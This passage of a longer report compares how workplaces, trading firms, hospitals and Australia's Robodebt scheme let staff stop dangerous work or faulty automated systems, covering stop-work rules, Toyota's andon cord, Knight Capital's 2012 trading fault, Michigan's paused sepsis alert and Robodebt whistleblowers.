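| NIST directive | Staff for their own activity, the safety office for any activity | For staff, a reasonable, good-faith belief in imminent danger | The line manager, or the Chief Safety Officer for the safety office's orders | None in the directive itself |
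| European Union directive | Workers in danger | Serious, imminent and unavoidable danger | The employer, who normally may not ask workers back while the danger lasts | No disadvantage for leaving |

In all three, many people can stop the work and few can restart it. International labour law has a similar asymmetry. Under the International Labour Organization's Convention 155, quoted in a handbook by Malaysia's safety regulator (DOSH, 2026), a worker who has reasonable justification to believe there is a danger reports it, and the employer cannot require anyone to return until it has dealt with any continuing danger.

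The asymmetry makes sense when a needless stop wastes some time and a premature restart could kill someone. It also makes sense because a worker can stop a job after noticing a single hazard, whereas the person who restarts it needs grounds for thinking that the hazard has gone. But none of the three rules requires the person who restarts the job to be independent. A line manager at NIST may well be responsible for finishing the stopped work, which is presumably why staff can take the matter to someone above the manager.

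### Authority that goes unused

A stop-work policy can exist for years without anyone stopping work. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, describes a safety manager at a construction company who credited the firm's improved safety record partly to such a policy. He had proposed it about ten years earlier and could not recall a single time that work had stopped. He believed the policy had set the tone, and workers had told him about conversations they'd had about safety. He may have been right, since a policy can change how people work without anyone invoking it, but a policy that everyone ignored would also have led to no stoppages.

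The IRMI article lists reasons why a worker might not stop someone else's dangerous work. The other person may have more experience or work for a different company. The worker may fear ridicule if there turns out to be no danger, or may not know what the supervisor would consider serious enough to justify stopping. People also tend to wait for each other. In one of the bystander experiments that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané made famous, 70% of participants helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, and about 40% when others were present.

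Perez gives an extreme example from February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later. The hazard was visible, and anyone could have pressed the button without permission or expertise. Such inaction is unusual, though. In a study Perez cites of public conflicts caught on camera, at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten.

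Pilots' failure to stop is harder to explain, because they have training, a written trigger and their own lives at stake. Airlines define a stable approach by limits on speed, descent rate and alignment with the runway. If an aircraft is outside those limits at a set height, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research body, reported in its 2017 study of go-around decisions that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. It found that many pilots considered the limits unrealistic and that airline managers did little about breaches. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, and each safe landing seems to confirm that the limits are too strict. A precise trigger evidently doesn't ensure that people will stop if they think it goes off too often.

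On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon tested whether the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well had sealed it. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. The crew accepted a theory that the reading was a harmless effect of heavy fluid in the well, relied on a second reading from a different pipe, and carried on. The blowout that evening killed eleven people.

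BP, which owned the well, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, both already had stop-work policies. But the joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator found that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the disaster. Fear of reprisals may be one reason they didn't stop. The presidential commission on the disaster cited a survey from the month before, in which 46% of participating crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, though the survey also found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. The pressure test suggests a simpler explanation, that the crew saw no reason to stop because they had persuaded themselves the reading was harmless.

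The regulator responded in part by making the policy compulsory. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) lists the 2013 rule among the measures that followed the recommendations of several investigation teams. The rule let regulators enforce a ban on reprisals and added a named person who decides on restarting work, but it can't do much about a crew that misreads a test.

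### Stopping as part of the job

Two studies have looked at how workers see the decision to stop. In one, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as the individual's willingness, and that a formal authority to stop needs a supportive environment. Workers described fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their credibility and worries about job security. A written policy helped because workers could point to it as their reason for stopping. Focus groups collect what people remember and are willing to tell their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone stops.

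For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one of the researchers spent three months at a water utility, riding along with six repair crews (ten operators in all) as they fixed leaks and burst pipes. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, in some cases after only looking at the site.

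Weber and colleagues had already found that transferring work to someone else is one form of stopping, and it was the usual form at the utility. A crew would call the dispatch office, describe what the job needed and drive on to the next one. They might do this because the job needed a larger crew or different tools, would outlast the shift, or would cut off many households' water around dinner time. Nobody asked the crews to justify these decisions, and the crews did not think of them as safety decisions. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of tiredness and had been taken seriously and not punished.

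These numbers are not comparable with counts of stops for imminent danger. Havinga and colleagues counted every job that a crew did not finish, or considered not finishing, at the assigned time with its standard crew, and much of that is ordinary scheduling. They also studied only one organisation and are cautious about generalising from it. But the study shows how much easier it is for workers to stop when they can present stopping as the best way to get the job done.

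Crews rarely stopped work because of written safety procedures. They had to complete a checklist before hazardous activities, and if they could not meet a requirement, they were supposed to cancel the job unless they had special permission. All but one of the crews said that at least one of that day's checklists contained items they considered impossible. Some ticked these items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they all went on to do the work in much the same way. The researcher saw only one job stop because of a checklist requirement, when an operator realised that the site lay inside a rail corridor and that he needed a railway observer. He remembered the requirement without opening the checklist.

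Whether crews stopped depended on whether stopping would improve anything. Somebody could arrange a railway observer, so the next crew would work more safely. But no crew could meet the impossible items, so cancelling a job over one would only have passed the problem to colleagues. Crews were also reluctant to leave a job once they had dug a hole, because an open hole endangers the public, and tended to continue with urgent jobs when no replacement crew was free.

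Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that assertiveness training and stop-work policies are the best way to get people to stop dangerous work. They note that assertiveness training in aviation has made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but researchers have not found that the wider training programmes improve safety. They recommend giving workers another way to get the job done, such as a specialised team that can take it over.

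### The cord that calls for help

Toyota's assembly lines have the best-known stopping device in industry, an overhead cord that workers can pull when they notice a problem. People often misunderstand it. *Andon*, a guide in Toyota UK's magazine, describes pulling the cord as automatically halting production. Toyota's 1992 booklet on its production system, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), gives a more exact account.

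When a worker pulls a cord or pushes a button, a numbered lamp lights up on a large signboard called the andon, Japanese for "lamp", and shows the supervisor which workstation needs help. The line keeps moving toward the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, where it will stop unless the problem is solved first. According to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, the team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to reach the worker and help solve the problem. If they solve it in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. If they don't, one segment of the line stops, and stocks of vehicles between segments keep the next segment supplied for about ten minutes at most.

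Waiting until the line reaches the fixed position gives the leader time to prevent a stop, and it also means that any stop happens in a safe state. Everyone on the segment has just finished a job, so the halt does not interrupt anyone mid-task and risk causing new defects. An audible alarm announces the restart because the workers have to get back in step with each other.

Workers use the cord often. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) quotes a BBC report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a figure of 5,000 pulls a day for about 2,000 vehicles, citing the plant's virtual tour. Over a five-day week, that would be more than twelve times the BBC's number, too large a gap to be normal variation. The sources may count different things or describe different years.

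Neither figure comes with a count of stops, for which the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The consultant Mark Graban visited Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and reported in his blog post *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) that workers pulled the cord almost constantly, but that he saw the line stop only once. Many pulls have nothing to do with defects. A writer for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, found that a segment of the line could expect at least one pull an hour, and that the pulls he saw came from workers who were running late.

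Helping workers quickly requires enough staff. Takaoka had an average of one team leader for every eight workers, and part of a leader's job was to wait for the next call. Liker and Meier advise against installing the cord until a company has such leaders and a stable process, because frequent problems would otherwise overwhelm the leaders.

The same BBC report compared Georgetown with a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers had a similar cord and pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker gave Graban a more specific account. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created the team leader role, but its finance department then told the plant that it might abolish the role unless a comparison with a sister plant without team leaders showed the role's value. Liker thinks the approach would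 have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it. Two factories and one week's numbers aren't enough to establish the cause, but it's unlikely that Ford's workers pulled the cord a thousand times less often simply because they had fewer problems.

Graban's own explanation is that pulling the cord exposes the worker personally. It lights up her station number, brings a supervisor over and risks making her look foolish. If she does nothing, the defect turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't linked to anyone. He thinks what the supervisor does in the first few seconds, particularly after a false alarm, decides whether she pulls the cord again.

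Hospitals have copied the idea. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle introduced its Patient Safety Alert system in 2002, after its executives had studied Toyota's methods. Staff who encounter a situation likely to harm a patient must report it immediately and stop any activity that could cause further harm. Senior staff then investigate. The hospital received a few alerts a month at first and several hundred a month some years later. This growth probably reflects a greater willingness to report, since the hospital is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous. But alerts vary in seriousness, and we can't infer from their number how often anyone halted a procedure. Graban has also seen a hospital whose "stop the line" mechanism was an email inbox, or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

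### How far the comparison holds for decision systems

Some of this applies directly to offices. A frontline reviewer, like an assembly worker, often sees the fault before anyone with power over the system does, and she also suffers personally for raising it while others benefit. The response she gets probably matters as much as her formal rights. The clinicians in Boston who typed furious comments into the alert software were reporting a fault, much as an assembly worker does by pulling a cord, but no one responded as a team leader would.

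Toyota's arrangement also shows that a stop can be partial. Just as Toyota can stop one segment of the line, an agency could suspend one rule or one type of decision while the rest of the software kept running. And just as the line stops at a fixed position, the agency could finish the cases in progress, or hold them in a known condition, before the system halts.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to the kind of harm. Physical danger on a rig or a building site is usually visible and immediate, and it often threatens the person who can stop the work. A wrong benefit decision harms someone who is absent, perhaps weeks later when the rent is due. The reviewer might never hear of it, and some faults become visible only when someone pools cases from many reviewers. Stop-work rules that require an imminent danger of death or serious injury would rarely apply to such decisions, for the same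 reason that Korea's emergency shutdown would rarely apply.

Handing the work to someone else was the easiest way to stop at the water utility, but it does not help against a systematic error. A reviewer who passes a suspicious case to a colleague passes it to someone who uses the same faulty software. Similarly, the crews with the impossible checklist items saw no point in cancelling a job when the next crew would face the same conditions, and they found a way to carry on. A reviewer who overrides the output case by case is also finding a way to carry on. To do better, she would need an alternative that does not depend on the system, such as a team that can decide the affected cases by hand.

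A mistaken stop can also do far more harm in a payment system than in repair work. When a repair crew hands over a job without good reason, one household waits longer for its repair. If one of forty reviewers could halt a payment system on her own judgment, her mistake would delay everyone's money. This weakens the case for giving every reviewer the full power to stop, which assumes that needless stops do little harm. The case for letting every reviewer call for help, as a Toyota worker does, is unaffected, because an unnecessary call takes a few minutes of someone's time.

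Benefits software is also harder to restart than offshore equipment. An offshore manager can often inspect the equipment and see that a leak has stopped, but checking that the software now calculates correctly requires running it on cases with known answers, including the kind that went wrong. The people able to do this may work for the company that supplied the software.

Pilots continue nearly all unstable landing approaches, even though they are at risk themselves. Reviewers face no physical risk and often cannot see the harm, so they have less reason to stop a system. A written right to stop it would therefore probably go unused in many offices.

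## How do trading firms and hospitals stop automated systems?

Trading firms and hospitals let only a few people switch off software, and how quickly everyone else can reach those people matters most. EU law requires a trading firm to be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and its compliance staff must always be able to contact somebody who can do it. Hospitals mostly make their own arrangements. In April 2020, a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital turned off an alert after nurses complained about it.

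### What EU law requires of a trading firm

The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which means that in an emergency a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all connected trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks or clients. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, an entry in a legal database, lists no changes to the article since it began to apply in January 2018.

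The words "any or all" allow partial suspension, which the AI Act's provision on suspension does not mention. For this to work, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel all its orders to remove those from one algorithm.

Kill functionality cancels orders waiting in the market, but it doesn't undo completed trades, and an algorithm still running could send new orders a moment later. Article 14 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without causing disorderly trading, and for managing the remaining orders and positions by other means. If a firm stops an algorithm that has bought shares and was about to sell them, someone still has to sell the shares. The AI Act doesn't define "safe state", but a trading firm has to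 work out its own in advance and test the plan every year.

The regulation doesn't assign access to the kill functionality to a particular job. Article 2(2) requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, to have direct access to it or to be in contact "at all times" with the people who do. Article 3 gives risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge the people running the algorithms when trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. However, Article 18 requires the firm to limit the number of people with critical access to its IT systems.

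Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. None of the stop-work rules in the previous section requires such tests.

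A compliance officer without direct access to the kill functionality can ask someone who has it for a halt, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to obey. Each firm must have a policy on using the kill functionality, and any rule about what triggers a halt and who decides would have to be in that policy.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), told a firm that it could use a combination of procedures and switches instead of a single button that cancels everything, as long as a single decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. This test is more useful than the AI Act's "'stop' button or a similar procedure" because it concerns what happens after the decision, so a form that waits in an IT department's queue would fail it.

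Some stops are automatic. Under Article 15, firms must set limits that block orders with an abnormal price, value or size. They must also count how often a trading strategy repeats, and the system must disable itself after a preset number of executions until a designated staff member turns it back on. Exchanges have their own stop under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), so they can act when a firm can't.

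| Measure | What it stops | What sets it off | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (2017/589, Article 15(1)) | Orders outside the limits | The order itself | The algorithm, which can send more orders |
| Execution throttle (Article 15(3)) | The trading system | A preset number of repeated executions | Completed trades |
| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Any or all unexecuted orders | A decision by the firm | The algorithm and completed trades |
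| Shutdown (Article 14) | An algorithm or a trading system | A decision under the firm's continuity plan | Orders and positions that staff must manage another way |
| The venue's kill functionality (2017/584, Article 18) | A member's unexecuted orders on that venue | A request from a member that cannot delete its own orders, erroneous duplicates, or a suspension by the venue's operator or the regulator | The member's orders elsewhere |

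In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA says that traders should not be able to override the Article 15 blocks themselves, even with someone else's consent, and that any change to the limits should involve the risk and compliance functions. It also says that if a firm uses another company's algorithm, the contract should let the firm suspend trading without that company's consent or help. A similar contract term would be worth adopting for benefits or credit software, where the supplier may host the system and be the only one able to turn off a single rule.

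According to the briefing, ESMA and the national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were "not always robust".

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a software fault. Its staff could see something was wrong when the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

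The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order (the parent) into smaller orders (the children) and sends them to the market. Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

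The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg without it. The new code then reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. The flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

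The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when orders for pre-market trading reached the router. An internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff, naming the router and describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything.

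Once the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which one was producing the positions.

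Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The router stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with unwanted net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of the fault.

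The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff in a serious incident. Knight's technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. It doesn't mention a kill switch, but the SEC treated guidance on disconnecting as part of that duty.

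One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using leftover test data after an exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight seems to have most lacked permission to stop first and diagnose later. Its staff didn't know which part of the system was faulty, so they couldn't halt only that part. Disconnecting the whole router would have required no diagnosis. It would have interrupted legitimate customer orders, a real cost because the router carried about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, but it's hard to believe that cost would have come near $10 million a minute. The failed repair also supports halting first, because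 a wrong guess about the cause does far less damage when the system is off.

Article 12 kill functionality would have helped Knight only a little, because the router would have replaced any orders staff cancelled. The execution throttle would have helped more if Knight had applied it to the router and set the threshold low enough. In its briefing, ESMA also asks firms to apply their size limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. Each of Knight's child orders could look normal while their total was thousands of times too large. The SEC likewise criticised Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

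Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a reason to consider how they would shut off their own systems.

### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The model came from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, and alerted staff when a patient's score reached a threshold. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, briefly describes the decision and attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch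 between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later applied to. The pandemic had changed who was in hospital, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by Karandeep Singh, a co-author of both papers, made the decision. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* names Singh as head of the Clinical Intelligence Committee.

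Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' impression against the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Time | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
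| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and were emptying, which hid the change for the first week. The share of patients with an alert was already rising, but the total number was slightly lower than before. The total jumped in the third week, and Michigan stopped the alerts within about a week. If the other hospitals' figures are a fair guide to Michigan's, the committee acted quickly once the problem was obvious on the wards, but someone watching the share instead of the total could have spotted it up to two weeks earlier.

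It is less clear that the alerts had become inaccurate. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. They noted that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, which would also increase the number of correct alerts, and that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. The halt was therefore based on the burden on nurses, and nobody has published proof that the error rate had risen. That seems a reasonable basis for pausing an alert, which has no value if nobody has time to respond to it, but it would be a much weaker basis for suspending a system that patients or claimants depend on.

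Neither paper mentions a replacement for the alert. Doctors and nurses presumably kept looking for sepsis by examining patients and reading their charts and test results. They can't have lost much without the alert. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh and his colleagues describe a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. But clinicians do miss sepsis, as the same article acknowledges, and some of the discontinued alerts would have been correct.

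The hospital probably stopped the alerts but kept the model running. The 24-hospital study used scores up to 25 April 2020 and shows no drop in patient numbers around the time of the pause, which suggests that the model was still scoring Michigan's patients. The hospital also seems to have turned the alerts back on later. When the 24-hospital study came out, Singh spoke in the present tense of the threshold his hospital used, although Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model.

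### Who can stop clinical software when there is no emergency rule?

Michigan's halt worked without a detailed rule, and the hospital's current rules still don't contain one. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* schedules a 90-minute meeting each month, with extra meetings for special topics. Endorsing a new AI tool requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine voting departments represented. A new model normally runs in the background for six months before the committee decides whether staff should see its output. The charter does not cover how to suspend a tool already in use, whether a chair can do so alone between meetings, or how a nurse should request it.

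This may not matter much while the chair is a doctor who studies these models and takes complaints seriously, but it could under a less attentive chair or when a fault can't wait for a meeting. If the committee also applied its endorsement rule to suspensions, a single department could keep a faulty tool running.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend a clearer division of work. Frontline clinicians should report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgment, and the committee should monitor the model, make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did about the problems they reported. Their letter lists fourteen causes of dataset shift with a remedy for each, but it mentions temporarily deactivating the model for only one, new diseases and other unexpected events. For most of the others, the advice is to retrain, recalibrate or redesign the model. That can take months, and a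 hospital needs to know whether to leave the alert on in the meantime.

In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer makes sure that the organisation identifies how the software could harm patients and keeps a documented safety case. Top management decides whether to put the software into use, and the standard gives the officer no separate power to turn it off. A hospital can delegate that power to the officer. Otherwise, the officer can advise a halt and press for it. A trading firm's compliance officer who has no access to the kill functionality is in a similar position, except that the firm must keep her in contact with someone who does.

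### Time, authority and what carries on

Trading firms stop systems faster than hospitals do, mainly because their faults do damage faster. A three-week delay was tolerable for an alert that wasted nurses' time, but Knight lost some $30 million in three minutes. A committee is too slow to supervise a trading algorithm, so the EU rules rely on automatic limits and people on call. Benefits software often falls in between. If an agency sends debt notices once a week, a fault found between batches does no further harm until the next one, so a committee that can meet at a day's notice is fast enough.

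Knight and Michigan both had an incentive to stop their systems, because Knight was losing its own money and Michigan's nurses were dealing with the surplus alerts themselves. Knight's staff still took 45 minutes, so even an organisation with a strong incentive needs to decide beforehand who may disconnect what. An agency whose software underpays claimants has a weaker incentive, since the loss falls on other people and may even look like a saving.

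The biggest difference is what continues when the software is off. Bedside care continued at Michigan because the alert only advised staff who were already providing it. A trading firm has no staff who could place thousands of orders by hand, so its plans focus on leaving the market safely, and its customers can use another broker. Benefits claimants can't switch agencies, so a halt is safe for them only if payments continue.

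Hospitals have manual routines for the loss of an entire system, such as paper charts and order forms for when the electronic record fails. A missing alert is much harder to notice than a failed record, as the Boston hospital found when its thyroid reminders disappeared for more than three years. Staff can just as easily miss the absence of an alert that a hospital switches off on purpose, so the hospital has to tell those who rely on it.

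Neither field has a clear restart condition. The EU regulation requires a designated person to re-enable a system that its execution throttle has disabled, but doesn't specify what that person must check first. Trading firms and hospitals do have ways to gather evidence for the decision. Trading firms must keep a test environment separate from the live market, and a hospital can let a model score patients without displaying the scores, as Michigan does with new models. Staff can then compare the hidden scores with patients' outcomes before deciding whether to turn the alert back on.

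## What happened when staff tried to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme?

Australian public servants warned for five years that the Robodebt scheme was wrong, and one had part of it switched off for a while, but none managed to end it. The scheme calculated debts that people on benefits supposedly owed the government. It ran from 2015 until November 2019, when the government stopped using the main calculation method because the Solicitor-General, its senior barrister, had advised that it could not prove a debt.

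The Department of Human Services operated the scheme and ran Centrelink, which pays benefits. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated both departments in 2022 and 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the Commission's findings by chapter.

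### How averaging turned correct payments into debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office data covered whole years. Robodebt divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and claim benefits in the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with A$1,000 of income is entitled to nothing. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights she worked, but that doesn't help her because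 she claimed no benefits then.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, as the social security researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Before Robodebt, staff used averaging occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. In 2014, before the scheme launched, the Department of Human Services found in its own analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff worked out by hand.

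Recipients had to prove the calculation wrong. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited them to provide evidence and demanded repayment if they failed to show that they had reported their income correctly. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some needed payslips at least five years old.

The hospital faults described earlier stayed hidden because nobody could see enough cases. Robodebt's error was in its formula, so anyone who understood the formula could predict whom it would harm. Staff could find the error without a statistical test, but they needed someone to act on it.

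### Objections before the launch

The first objections came from the Department of Social Services. In November 2014, David Mason, its acting director for means testing, wrote that the department would not support the proposal because averaging did not follow the legislation (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The department's lawyers also advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, another manager, Andrew Whitecross, strongly advised against the proposal.

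These warnings did not get past the drafting stage. The Department of Human Services removed the references to averaging from its draft brief, and the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention it. Instead, the proposal contained an assurance to ministers that the way the department assessed income would not change. Nobody had answered the legal objection. The officials who prepared a response to it later accepted in evidence to the Royal Commission that their response contained no sensible reply to the legal advice.

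Officials in the Department of Human Services also failed to pass bad news upwards. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official. According to a November 2015 email, the general manager, Mark Withnell, had said the brief would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or whether her staff had been afraid to deliver them.

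### Colleen Taylor writes to her supervisor and then to the secretary

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, was the closest this case had to a frontline reviewer. According to The Canberra Times, she told the Royal Commission that staff had previously used averaging sparingly and had checked any discrepancy between the tax data and a person's declared income. She found that under the new process they could no longer collect the information they needed to investigate properly.

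In early 2016 a staff member wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk for compliance staff. She objected that her employer was asking staff to ignore evidence that no debt existed. Macdonald quotes her as saying this meant asking them "to commit a fraudulent act". She then took her concerns to her assistant director and director, but the department still launched the online version of the scheme in July 2016.

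Taylor had used the channels available to her, but they were poorly suited to a complaint that the procedure itself was wrong. A help desk normally tells staff how to apply a procedure. Supervisors and directors could pass the complaint on, but the Royal Commission found that the focus on savings meant "it was never an option to stop".

On 25 January 2017, Campbell, the head of the department, told all staff that it had not changed the way it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Taylor emailed her to say that there had been "a very dramatic change" in these methods over the previous 18 months. The Attorney-General's Department dates the email to the same day and The Canberra Times (2024) also dates it to January, but Macdonald dates it to February. Taylor was very probably replying to Campbell's message, since she used almost the same words, and she could have sent a reply in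 either month.

Taylor believed that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme, in which case telling her the facts might have been enough. But the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known since early 2015 that the proposal involved averaging. It found that she failed to engage with concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower. Escalation helps much less when the person at the top already knows about the practice and is defending it in public than when that person is unaware of the problem.

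Taylor resigned in July 2017 because she felt she had no other option. She received the Order of Australia Medal in 2024 for trying to intervene.

It is unclear how many of Taylor's colleagues raised similar objections. The public sector union, the CPSU, said the scheme had continued despite serious and sustained warnings from experts, including frontline staff. Its national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, had planned to publish members' descriptions of their experiences but decided they were too distressing. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from staff who said they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions date from after the scheme had become a national scandal, so they are weaker evidence of what staff said at the time than Taylor's emails.

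SBS reported that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that the Department of Human Services had an intimidating senior leadership and that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy. Both might have led staff to keep quiet.

### A director turns part of the system off

Tenille Collins had doubts about the scheme from the beginning. As an assistant director in 2014, she was concerned that the department was putting the proposal forward without testing it with policy experts, lawyers or outside groups. The system issued a debt automatically if a person had not responded after 21 days. By late 2016 Collins was a director and, unlike Taylor, she was able to have this step turned off. She did so without telling her superior, and the department turned it back on in early 2017.

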